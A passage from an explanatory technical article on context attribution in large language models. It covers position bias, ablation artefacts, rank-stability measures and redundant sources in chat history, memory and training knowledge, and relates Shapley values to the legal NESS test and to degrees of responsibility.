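Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much position affects accuracy in recent models. They gave each model 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions, using 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and between 2.1 and 3.5 points for the seven larger models, which included DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions, so some of it may be chance.

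The gaps were often larger in other languages, reaching 9.8 points in Spanish for Qwen3-1.7B and 6.2 in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4. Li and colleagues say that models that reason at length before answering have almost no position bias.

Position may still affect attribution despite these results, because accuracy changes only when the answer changes. A fall in probability from 0.97 to 0.90 would usually leave the answer correct, but leave-one-out would still give one copy eight times the score of the other.

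Randl and colleagues measured the scores themselves, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question came with ten retrieved documents, averaging 50 to 90 words each. When the documents were in the retriever's order, the first ones got higher scores on average. After shuffling, the average scores were about even across positions. The higher scores for early documents may therefore have reflected relevance rather than position, although the prompt also described the documents as sorted by relevance. Randl and colleagues suggest that the contexts were short enough for the models to process in full.

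Similar averages across the ten positions don't rule out the effect that Nematov and colleagues found. If only a minority of questions had near-duplicates, a preference for the earlier duplicate would barely change those averages.

Position effects also vary between models. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) varied the slant of the documents at each position and measured the slant of the output. Early and late documents had more influence on Mistral, while influence on Qwen was more even across positions. A result for one model may not apply to another, even with the same documents in the same order.

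### When the boundaries between sources move

Scores also depend on how the text is divided into sources. Suppose three sentences each state the answer. As separate sources, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a random-removal score of 0.25. If we merge the first two into one source, only two sources state the answer, and each scores 0.5 under both methods. The third sentence's score has risen, although the text and the response are the same. If we merge all three, the single source scores 1 under every removal method, including leave-one-out, which gave each sentence 0 when they were separate.

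A small edit can move the boundaries between the pieces of text being scored. Replacing a full stop with a semicolon may merge two sentences. If a tool cuts the context every 100 words, one extra word near the top moves every later boundary. Two copies of the same information that were in separate pieces may then end up in the same one.

MExGen, a system by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, can divide the context into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. It finds phrases by parsing each sentence's grammar, so rewording a sentence can change how MExGen divides it. Like AttriBoT, it subdivides only the highest-scoring parts, so one of two near-duplicates might get scores for its individual phrases while the other keeps a single score.

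To compare scores before and after an edit, we have to divide the context into sources the same way both times. If the edit makes that impossible, we can group the sources into larger parts that match in both versions, such as paragraphs, and remove each part as a whole. Adding up the scores of the individual sources isn't equivalent if a paragraph repeats the answer, for the same reason that AttriBoT's paragraph shortcut fails in that case.

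### When the ablated prompt is unusual

An ablated prompt may contain an answer to a missing question or a pronoun with nothing to refer to. Such text is rare in training data, so the probability of the response can fall for reasons other than the missing information.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) reports results for recent models on tasks that ask whether one statement follows from another. With the nouns removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96–99% of the items in three datasets, and Qwen3.8-27B gave the same answer to 90% of the items in one of them. With the text intact, the most common answer made up 51–64%. Correcting for this shift recovered up to 10 percentage points of accuracy, so part of the lost accuracy came from a bias towards one answer rather than from missing information. The OLMo 3 models were less affected.

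Removing one passage damages a text far less than removing every noun, so the effect on context attribution is probably smaller. But even a small effect matters for near-duplicates, because their scores can be small too. If deleting any passage lowered the log-probability by up to 0.05 just by making the prompt less natural, that could account for the whole score of a near-duplicate that scores 0.02.

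Removing the question is an extreme case because it disrupts the response whatever the passages contain. In an example from Sengupta and colleagues, a removal method gave the question 92% of the credit and gave none to three of the other four parts of the prompt. MExGen avoids this by letting users exclude parts of the prompt, such as templates and system instructions, from scoring.

Deleting a source moves the later ones up, while replacing it with a placeholder keeps them in place. In Nematov and colleagues' design, deleting the first duplicate moves the second to the top, but a placeholder would leave it in second place. Scores could therefore depend on position even when the response is fixed. A placeholder such as "document removed" also indicates that something is missing, which may make the model less likely to answer.

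*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues for replacing words with a special mask token because this removes their meaning without adding an unusual signal. This may not be true for models that rarely or never saw the token in training.

Randl and colleagues applied integrated gradients to two retrieval models, using four different replacements. They measured how well the resulting scores predicted the effect of masking tokens, on a scale where random scores get about 0. For one retriever, the unknown-word token got 0.73, all-zero embeddings 0.68, the padding token 0.67 and the mask token 0.61. The unknown-word token was also best for the other retriever. These models find documents rather than write text, but the results show that the choice of replacement can change the scores even when the replacements have no content of their own.

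More natural replacements have problems too. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes methods that average over several plausible replacements or use a second model to fill the gap, and notes that they are often complex and can introduce artefacts. Filling the gap is especially risky when evidence repeats, because a model that can see the remaining copy might restore the removed fact.

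Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead keep ablated prompts close to the original. One of their methods, C-LIME, fits a linear formula as LIME does but removes only a few sources at a time. If the limit is two and the context contains three copies of a fact, every ablation leaves at least one copy in place. In the duplicate example, v then never changes, so all three copies score 0 however many ablations we run.

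### How stability measures treat near-ties

Researchers often use rank correlation or top-k overlap to measure how much scores move after an edit. Spearman's rank correlation compares the rankings before and after the edit and is 1 if they are identical. Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring sources that remain in the top k after the edit. Both ignore the size of the differences between scores.

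The table gives invented scores for five sources. A and B both state the answer, and the others are irrelevant.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Spearman | Top-1 overlap | Top-3 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | | | |
| After a harmless edit | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0% | 67% |
| After a large shift | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

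The harmless edit changes no score by more than 0.02, but the Spearman correlation drops to 0.5 and the top source changes. Most of the drop in correlation comes from C and E, which contribute almost nothing to the output. After the large shift, B has lost nearly all its credit, yet all three measures show perfect stability.

Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is 0.998 after the harmless edit and 0.66 after the large shift. Total absolute change, a simpler measure, is 0.06 and 0.88, respectively.

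Top-k overlap also depends heavily on k. In this example, top-2 overlap is 100% in both cases, and top-5 overlap is always 100% because there are only five sources. Sengupta and colleagues used Spearman correlation and top-5 overlap in their tests of reordering and paraphrase, and they warn that high rank stability can be misleading when a context is redundant.

Randl and colleagues found a related problem when they compared a retriever's ranking with the generator's scores. Most documents scored either high or near zero, and Spearman correlation magnified small differences among the documents the generator had ignored. They instead count a document as used if its share of the positive scores is more than 1.5 times an equal share. With five sources, the cutoff is 30%. A and B both pass it before and after the harmless edit, but only A passes after the large shift.

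This cutoff works less well when many sources repeat the answer. With ten documents, the cutoff is 15%. If seven of them are copies that split all the credit equally, each gets 14.3%, so none counts as used.

### Testing what caused a shift

The simplest test is to score the same response under both orders. We do this for the response generated from the original order, then for the one generated from the new order. In the invented Blimpton numbers, A leads by 8 in both orders when the response uses A's words, and B leads by 8 in both orders when it uses B's. The response's wording therefore explains the shift. If A's lead had changed with the order while the response stayed fixed, position would have played a part.

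The model might not have written the saved response in the new order, so we should also compare the response's total log-probability in the two orders. If it falls from −1 to −12 with both copies present, the reordering has changed how the model responds to the full context, even if the copies' ranking is the same.

A second check is to measure how much the scores move after edits that shouldn't matter. Because models may react to any change in a prompt, *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends comparing a targeted edit with harmless ones. For attribution, we could reword an irrelevant passage or swap two irrelevant ones. If that changes A's lead by 0.03 on average, a change of 0.02 after swapping the copies is not evidence that the model's reliance has changed. Methods that sample ablations should use the same sets of kept sources for every version, so that sampling noise doesn't add to the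 difference.

Repeating the test with both deletion and a placeholder can reveal an artefact of the ablation. If the lead changes only when a placeholder keeps the sources in place, position is probably responsible. A change that appears with one placeholder but not another more likely comes from the placeholder itself. If removing both copies together lowers the log-probability of the fixed response by 24 in both orders, the fact matters as much as before, and only the division of credit has changed.

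Ablation can't show which copy the model uses when it has both, but we can get some evidence by making the copies disagree. If we edit one passage to say the library opens at eleven and leave the other saying ten, we can see which hour the model reports with the passages in each order. But the contradiction may change how the model processes the passages, for example by making its answer depend on cues about which one is more reliable.

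## What if the copy is in the chat history, the response or the model's own knowledge?

In the examples so far, every copy of a fact was in a passage that received a score. But the same fact can appear in an earlier answer, in the part of the response the model has already written, or in what the model learned in training. When we remove a passage, the model can still get the fact from any of these sources, and a reader who looks only at the passages won't see why their scores are low.

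### Earlier answers as copies

Consider a conversation about Tollan library with three rounds:

1. The user asks when the library opens on Saturdays. A search system fetches a passage that says ten, and the assistant answers, "It opens at ten."
2. The user asks whether there is a café, and the assistant says yes.
3. The user asks when to arrive on Saturday, and the assistant answers, "At ten."

To explain the last answer, we score the passage and the first answer. Either one is enough to make "At ten" likely, so leave-one-out gives each 0 and the Shapley value gives each ½, as with any two copies. But here one copy caused the other. If we delete the passage from the transcript, the first answer remains, even though the assistant gave it only because the passage was in its context.

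We could instead delete the passage and have the model write the first answer again. Without the passage, it wouldn't say ten in the first round or the third, so the passage would score 1. Statisticians call this the total effect of the passage, and call its effect with the earlier answer left in place the direct effect. The direct effect shows that we can delete the passage to shorten the history before the next question. We need the total effect to find out where the hour came from, but running an attribution method once on a finished transcript gives only the direct effect.

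Redundancy is a more serious problem when the user corrects a fact. Suppose that in the second round the user says the library now opens at eleven, so the passage and the first answer are both copies of an outdated fact. Let the correct answer, "At eleven", have probability 0.95 with only the correction, 0.62 if one outdated copy is also present, and 0.60 with both. Deleting either the passage or the first answer raises the probability by only 0.02, but deleting both raises it by 0.35. If we always keep the correction, each outdated copy has a Shapley value of −0.175. Somebody who deletes only the passage will see almost no improvement and may wrongly conclude that the old opening time wasn't lowering the probability.

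### Tests on stored memory

Some assistants store notes from past conversations and retrieve a few for each new question. In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when these notes contain repeated errors. They measured v by the correctness of the answer, so a harmful memory gets a negative score. They proved that if any one of r interchangeable false memories lowers v by Δ, and adding more lowers it no further, each has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of −Δ/r.

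They tested this with the model Kimi-k2.6 on questions about ten long conversations, adding false memories to the five memories the system had retrieved. Their method, MeClear, estimates Shapley values from 16 random orderings of the memories. It then removes memories, starting with the most harmful, and checks whether the answer becomes correct. A question counts as fixed if the model answers correctly twice after the removal.

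| False memories | Leave-one-out: found | Leave-one-out: fixed | MeClear: found | MeClear: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (375 questions) | 68.3% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 89.6% |
| Two, interchangeable (285 questions) | 12.3% | 6.3% | 83.2% | 68.4% |

The researchers kept a redundant case only if either false memory alone would keep the answer wrong. Leave-one-out was therefore bound to do badly in the second row, and the result doesn't show how common such pairs are in real memory systems. Over all 745 questions, including 85 where two memories did harm only together, ContextCite fixed 81.5% and MeClear fixed 82.3%. We would expect similar scores, because with two copies, random removal and the Shapley value both give each copy half the credit. Larger groups of copies would be a harder test for ContextCite.

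One case tested with MeClear resembles the library example. The question was which month John had been in Italy. The correct answer was December 2023, but two false memories, worded differently, gave it as January 2023. The model's answer scored 1 with neither memory in context and 0.5 with either or both. Leave-one-out flagged neither memory, while MeClear gave them −0.094 and −0.219 and removed both.

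If the false memories had always caused a drop of 0.5, these two scores would have added up to −0.5, but they add up to only −0.313. The false memories probably caused a smaller drop in orders where the memories with the right date had not yet been added. MeClear also requires a way to tell whether an answer is correct, which a system in everyday use may not have.

Other work on memory handles copies differently. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) counts identical copies in one input as a single source, but two paraphrases would still compete for credit. *Beyond Marginal Influence* (2026) looks for a set of records that together preserve the agent's decision, so it can delete records in groups. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares the task score with a memory to the score with no memory. If we apply this comparison to each copy separately, every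 copy gets full credit because the other copies are absent.

In that last comparison, useful memories had an average score of +0.307, irrelevant ones −0.009 and harmful ones −0.033. The harmful memories scored only slightly below the irrelevant ones, possibly because the agent scored just 0.35 to 0.45 without any memory, so there was often no correct answer for a false memory to change.

### Following an answer back through the turns

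*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) uses the term "provenance collapse" for cases where the original source scores low because an assistant turn has already incorporated it. In the paper's example, an airline assistant promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A single attribution pass gave its highest score to a message that confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. The promise was based on the customer's health and an insurance record, which an earlier assistant turn had already combined.

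The Tokengeist method repeats the attribution step. It scores all the turns before the answer and selects up to three. If one of them is an assistant turn, it scores the turns before that one, and so on until it reaches a user message or a system instruction. If a selected turn is the output of a tool, such as a database lookup, it moves to the assistant turn that called the tool.

Tang and colleagues tested this on four small open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of original sources found for 3,099 passages of assistant text from TauBench, a set of airline and retail conversations. Ranges cover the four models, and single figures are averages.

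| Scoring method | Single pass | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 15% | 87% |
| ContextCite | 22–28% | 76–80% |
| Text similarity | 40% | 77% |

Text similarity doesn't measure influence, yet applying it repeatedly found 77% of the original sources. A high percentage therefore doesn't show that the individual links are right. On a stricter measure, which rates the links between turns from 0 to 100, text similarity scored 15 and attention scored 53. The links treated as correct are uncertain, because language models annotated them and people checked only samples. The annotations record where the information seems to have come from, which may differ from what caused the response.

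Original sources also tend to be further back in the conversation, and distance alone could lower their scores. On ConFETTI, a second set of conversations, a single attention pass found 65% of sources that were one step from the answer and at most four turns away. It found 32% of one-step sources at least ten turns away, and 30% of nearby sources two or three steps from the answer. In the larger groups, then, distance and the number of steps have about equal effects. Tang and colleagues conclude that the number of steps matters much more, but that conclusion depends on nearby sources four or more steps from the answer, a group they describe as too small to interpret.

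### When the response repeats itself

A copy can also appear within the response. Suppose the model writes, "The library opens at ten, so arrive at ten", and only one passage states the hour. Teacher forcing computes each token's probability with all the earlier response tokens in place, so the first "ten" is in the context when the second is scored.

| Part of the response | Probability with the passage | Probability without it | Fall in log-probability |
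|---|---|---|---|
| The library opens at | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| ten | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| , so arrive at | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| ten | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The passage scores 3.01 for the whole response, and nearly all of that comes from the first "ten". The model can predict the second "ten" from the first, so the passage adds almost nothing there. If a user selects only "so arrive at ten" and asks for its source, the passage scores 0.04. ContextCite attributes a selected sentence in this way.

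The problem is worse for models that reason at length before answering. The answer may appear several times in their reasoning, so the sources can all score close to zero for the final sentence even if the reasoning depended on them.

### Which question does the score answer?

*The Attribution Contract* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that an attribution score has no clear meaning until we specify five things: the quantity it divides up (such as log-probability), what stays fixed, which output it explains, how the model generates text, and which features can receive credit. The paper describes three main settings for ordinary language models, and they give very different results in the library example.

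| Question | What can receive credit | Result in the library example |
|---|---|---|
| What made the second "ten" likely? | The prompt and the earlier response | Almost all the credit goes to the first "ten" |
| What in the prompt made the second "ten" likely, given the response so far? | The prompt only | The passage scores 0.02 |
| What in the prompt made the whole response likely? | The prompt only | The passage scores 3.01 |

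Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating an answer to the first question as an answer about the prompt. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help predict "noir". If we hold those words fixed and credit only the prompt, the credit goes to "black".

This works because nothing earlier in the French sentence gives the dog's colour. But in the library example, the text we hold fixed already contains the hour, so the passage still scores only 0.02. Nguyen recommends the same approach for finding which part of a document led a model to invent a name in its summary. But if the summary has already used the name, the document will score close to zero for the second use.

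To find where the hour in "so arrive at ten" came from, which none of the three questions covers, we have to let the first half of the response change when we remove the passage. Nguyen's framework allows this, and Nguyen says the list of settings isn't exhaustive. Suppose the model writes a new first half each time and writes "ten" in the second half only if the first half contains it. The second "ten" then has probability 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.92 with the passage and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.05 without it. This raises the passage's score from 0.02 to 2.97.

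*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) avoids writing the response again. Its method, CAGE, scores how much each new token is influenced by all earlier ones, including those the model generated, then traces this influence back to the prompt. Suppose the second "ten" gets 80% of its influence from the first "ten" and 5% directly from the passage, and the first "ten" gets 90% from the passage. The passage's total share is then 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77. Any errors that repetition causes in the individual scores carry over to this total.

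Nguyen measured how much the choice of attribution question matters, using integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B and 120 general-knowledge questions with answers of at most 16 tokens. The earlier response received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25%, the system instructions 10%, and formatting tokens the rest. Holding the earlier response fixed changed how the prompt tokens ranked by score, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two versions.

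Changing only the output scale reordered the tokens at least as much, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.62. Some of this reordering may be numerical error, because OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and the choice can switch abruptly along the path that integrated gradients follows. Even with 200 steps, the sum of the scores differed from the total it should equal by a median of 47%.

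Specifying the question also doesn't determine how to divide credit among copies. Even with the same specification on all five of Nguyen's points, leave-one-out can give each of two duplicate passages a score of 0 while the Shapley value gives each ½.

### Knowledge from training

If the model already knows the answer, ablating the context doesn't remove that knowledge. Suppose the response has probability 0.96 with no context and 0.98 with a passage that states the answer. The passage scores 0.02 under leave-one-out, the Shapley value and unpenalised random removal. The Shapley value can credit copies in the context because it includes subsets where the other copies are missing, but no subset removes what the model learned in training. The probability with no context, v(∅), is therefore high, which leaves little credit for the passage.

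*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested this by training models on facts that also appeared in the context. It used LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. Each context had three passages from the training documents and three from documents held out of training. After training, LLaMA3-8B's accuracy without any context rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 53.8% to 96.8%.

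After training, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted lower, as expected from the rise in v(∅). TokenShapley's scores barely changed, because they don't depend on how likely the response is.

The researchers also used rank-biased overlap to compare each method's rankings of the passages before and after training. This measure gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. The last row shows the value calculated for two random rankings of six passages.

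| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random rankings | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |

Several of these results are barely better than chance. But the comparison has no control, such as a model trained on unrelated text. All six passages were relevant to the question, so some probably overlapped, and passages with nearly equal scores could have changed order after training on any text.

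The researchers argue that a faithful method should rank a passage the same way whether or not the model already knows its content. That would make sense for a measure of support, but a measure of cause should give a lower score when the model knows the content, because its response then depends less on the passage.

### Can scores show where the knowledge came from?

The same study tried to use the scores to tell which passages came from the training documents. The best result, from TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B, was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

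The test used only questions that the model answered correctly without context after training, but not before. For these questions, the model could usually answer without any of the six passages, including the three it had never seen. Removal scores should therefore be low for seen and unseen passages alike. These scores depend on whether the model knows the answer, which isn't the same as whether it has read a particular document.

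The rule for turning leave-one-out scores into labels adds its own errors. It sets negative scores to zero, then divides each score by the total to get each passage's share. With k passages, those with a share of at least 1/k are labeled as information from the context, and the rest as knowledge from training. Suppose the six scores are 0.004, 0.003, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0. The first two passages have shares of 40% and 30%, above the cutoff of 16.7%, so they are labeled as information from the context. The labels would be the same if every score were a thousand times as large, because the rule uses only the shares.

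If any score is positive, at least one passage must reach the cutoff, because the largest share can't be below the average. The rule therefore misses cases where the model already knew everything but one passage slightly raised the probability. The opposite error occurs when the context is redundant. If six passages all state the same invented fact, each has a leave-one-out score of 0, and the rule labels the content of all six as knowledge from training.

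For ContextCite and TracLLM, the researchers used a rule that accounts for the model's ability to answer without context. But the rule first divides each score by the highest one, so the top passage always counts as information from the context if its score is positive. A better cutoff would not have improved the results much, because on the two 8-billion-parameter models they stayed close to chance at every possible cutoff.

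Invented facts avoid much of this difficulty, which is why Nematov and colleagues asked about fictional places and Zhang and colleagues hid a made-up password. If the model can't know the answer, v(∅) is low, and low scores for passages that state the answer must have another explanation, such as copies elsewhere in the context. However, scores on such tests will tend to be higher than on real questions, where the model often knows at least part of the answer. An invented fact can also be easy to guess. A model that has never heard of Tollan library might still say that it opens at ten, but is very unlikely to guess a random eight-digit password.

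## Is there a correct score for interchangeable sources?

Even when the model can't answer from training and we compute every score exactly, the methods disagree about copies. Two copies score 0 each under leave-one-out and ½ each under the Shapley value. To find out whether either answer is correct, we can write down what we want from a score. Three demands seem reasonable:

- Equal treatment: identical sources get equal scores.
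- Adding up: the scores sum to the effect of the whole context, v(N) − v(∅).
- Copy invariance: adding a copy of a source leaves the original's score unchanged.

No method can meet all three requirements in the duplicate example. When only one source states the answer, the scores must add up to 1, so that source scores 1. If we add a copy, the original must still score 1 and the copy must match it, so the two scores sum to 2, even though the effect of the whole context is still 1.

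The conflict also arises when the copies are only partial substitutes. Suppose one copy alone raises v by a, and two copies together raise it by b. The demands are then that each copy scores a and that the two scores sum to b, which is possible only if b = 2a. This condition holds in the earlier example where each copy added 4 to the logit, since scores of 4 and 4 sum to the joint effect of 8. On the probability scale, one of those copies alone adds 0.76 and both together add 0.88, so the demands conflict again.

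A compromise between the demands doesn't help much. If each of two copies scores 0.75, the original has lost a quarter of its score and the total is still too high by a half. Every method has to give something up:

| Method | Scores of original and copy | Equal treatment | Adding up | Copy invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0 | yes | no | no |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | yes | yes | no |
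| Each source alone | 1, 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Credit to the earliest | 1, 0 | no | yes | yes |

Scoring each source alone means computing v with only that source and subtracting v(∅). This gives full credit to every copy but 0 to sources that work only together. The method in the last row adds the sources one at a time in a fixed order and credits each with the value it adds to those before it. That makes sense if the order comes from outside the prompt, such as from publication dates. If the method uses the order of the passages in the prompt, somebody can take all the credit from a passage by pasting a copy above it.

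Which demand to drop depends on how the scores are used. Suppose a news service pays publishers £1 per answer, divided according to their scores. The scores have to add up to a fixed total, or the bill grows whenever somebody republishes an article, so the service must accept that the original publisher is paid less when its article is copied. Someone checking whether each passage is enough for the answer by itself has no total to divide. Scoring each source alone is a better choice there, because a passage shouldn't lose credit when somebody copies it.

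### Causes that are each sufficient

Lawyers face the same problem when two people each start a fire, the fires merge, and they burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Under the traditional but-for test, an act caused a loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. The house would still have burned if only one person had started a fire, so neither person caused the loss under this test. *The Structural Model Interpretation of the NESS Test* (Baldwin and Neufeld, 2004) describes such results as non-intuitive. Leave-one-out applies the but-for test to one source at a time.

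Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed an alternative, the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Wright built on work by the philosopher J. L. Mackie and on a largely identical test by the legal scholars Hart and Honoré. Each fire passes the test because it forms a sufficient set by itself, and that set is no longer sufficient without the fire.

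A source i in the context passes the test if some set S of the other sources has v(S) = 0 and v(S with i) = 1. Every copy passes because S can be the empty set, but an irrelevant passage never passes.

Suppose v is always 0 or 1 and adding a source never lowers it. A source then has a positive Shapley value exactly when adding it to at least one set of other sources raises v, which is also the condition for passing the NESS test. The NESS test identifies the causes but doesn't determine how much credit each should get.

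Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, treat causation as a matter of degree. In their account, an event can be a cause even if the outcome doesn't currently depend on it, as long as the outcome would depend on it after some other changes. The event's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has responsibility 1, because changing that vote alone would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6.

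In the duplicate example, the answer depends on any one copy only after we remove the other k − 1, so each copy has responsibility 1/k. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar case in program checking, where a program must at some point reach a state with a certain property. If three of its states have that property, each of the three has responsibility 1/3.

For copies, these numbers match the Shapley values, but the two measures differ in general. In the 11–0 election, each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6 and a Shapley value of 1/11, so the degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6 and the Shapley values add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/6.

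The next table compares the measures on three library examples. In the last column, A gives the library's opening time. B says the library opens an hour after the market, and C gives the market's opening time, so B and C together also give the answer.

| Measure | Two copies | Two sources that work only together | A, or B with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test (leave-one-out) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
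| NESS test | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| Degree of responsibility | ½, ½ | 1, 1 | ½, ½, ½ |
| Shapley value | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅙, ⅙ |
| Each source alone | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

Responsibility gives A, B and C the same score because removing one other source is enough to make the answer depend on any of them. The Shapley value gives A four times as much as B because A can supply the answer on its own. Neither result is a mistake, since the two methods measure different things. Responsibility is based on the fewest other sources that must be removed before the answer depends on a given source, while the Shapley value divides the total credit for the answer among the sources.

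People's judgements seem closer to responsibility than to the but-for test. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's responsibility model predicted participants' answers more accurately than a simple counterfactual model did. This is evidence about how people share credit, not about what happens inside a language model.

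### Which copy did the work?

Chockler and Halpern also discuss a harder example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if Suzy hadn't thrown.

A simple causal model records only who threw and whether the bottle shattered. The two throws are interchangeable in that model, so both are causes and each has responsibility ½. A more detailed model also records whose rock hit the bottle, with the rule that Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't. Now only Suzy's throw is a cause. Its responsibility is 1, or ½ if we exclude the odd scenario in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses.

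A value function, like the simple model, records whether the bottle shatters for each combination of throws, and those results are the same in both models. This is why ablation can't show which of two copies a language model used when it had both. Showing that requires evidence about the mechanism, like the record of whose rock hit the bottle.

If we know that the model used only one copy but not which, a score of ½ for each can still be sensible. Chockler and Halpern define blame as the expected degree of responsibility given what somebody knows. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if two copies are equally likely to be the only one used, each has an expected responsibility of ½. This ½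 reflects our uncertainty and would change if we learned more about the model, whereas a Shapley value of ½ would not, because it comes from ablations whose results we already know.

### Correlated features and two Shapley values

Using the Shapley value also requires choosing a version of it. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sundararajan and Najmi that lists four versions for explaining models. The best-known dispute is over interventional and conditional values, which differ in how they fill in missing features.

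Take the earlier example of the instruction "Reply in French" and the remark "The customer lives in Lyon", which the model ignores. Each sentence still appears in half of the company's prompts, but suppose that only 90% of prompts, rather than all of them, contain both or neither. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example with this structure, in which a model ignores one of two correlated inputs. These are the values for a prompt with both sentences:

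| Sentences kept | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Instruction only | 1 | 1 |
| Remark only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when we keep only the remark, because 90% of the prompts that contain it also contain the instruction. The interventional Shapley values are 0.5 for the instruction and 0 for the remark. The conditional values are 0.3 and 0.2, so the remark gets 40% of the credit even though the model ignores it.

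Janzing and colleagues, as summarised by Sarpong and Commey, argue that conditional values confuse association with causation, and they recommend interventional values for almost all uses. Aas and colleagues favour conditional values for risk management. They argue that interventional values test the model on combinations that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this problem with a plot in which some test points lie well outside the range of the training data, so the model has to extrapolate.

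The two sides are partly answering different questions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares interventional and conditional values on loan applications and biological data. Loan applicants want to know what would change the model's decision, and interventional values were better at identifying changes that did so. Biologists want to know which genes matter, even if the model relied on a correlated gene instead. Conditional values found more of the true features when the model was a LASSO regression, which uses few features. Interventional values found more of them with elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, than with LASSO. So either the model or the attribution method can spread credit across correlated features.

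Sometimes the aim is to give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, in which lenders discriminate by neighbourhood. If a model uses postcodes but not race, an interventional value for race is zero, while a conditional value can reveal that postcode is a proxy for race. However, conditional values require a separate model of how the features depend on each other.

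A company whose prompts come from a fixed template could estimate that dependence from its logs. There is usually no obvious collection of similar prompts for ten passages that a search engine has just retrieved. Deleting text avoids this problem but can produce prompts that the model rarely saw in training, which is the objection Aas and colleagues raise.

Neither choice settles how to score copies. Suppose each of the company's prompts contains either two identical instructions to reply in French or none, and one is enough to get a French reply. If we fill in the missing instructions from one random prompt, both versions of v are 0.5 when neither instruction is kept and 1 when either or both are. Each copy therefore gets 0.25 under both versions. Both versions produce Shapley values, so the scores treat the copies equally, add up to the total, and break copy invariance.

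Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different conflict for correlated features. They show that a ranking can't be at once faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature above or below every other. When features are highly correlated, two equally good training runs can produce models that rely on them in opposite orders. A faithful ranking then has to change between the two models, which makes it unstable, and a complete ranking can't avoid the problem by calling the features tied.

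One study found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and showed that conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem when features have equal causal effects. It recommends averaging scores across at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. Context attribution explains one fixed model, so retraining doesn't cause instability there. The study also uses "complete" to mean something other than scores adding up, and copies with equal scores already tie.

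### What RISE measures

Sengupta and colleagues propose a method specifically for redundant contexts, called Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation (RISE). It scores each source by the information it gives about the output that the other sources don't. Let Y be the output and "rest" be every source except i. RISE starts from the conditional mutual information

I(i; Y | rest) = average of log [ p(Y | i, rest) / p(Y | rest) ],

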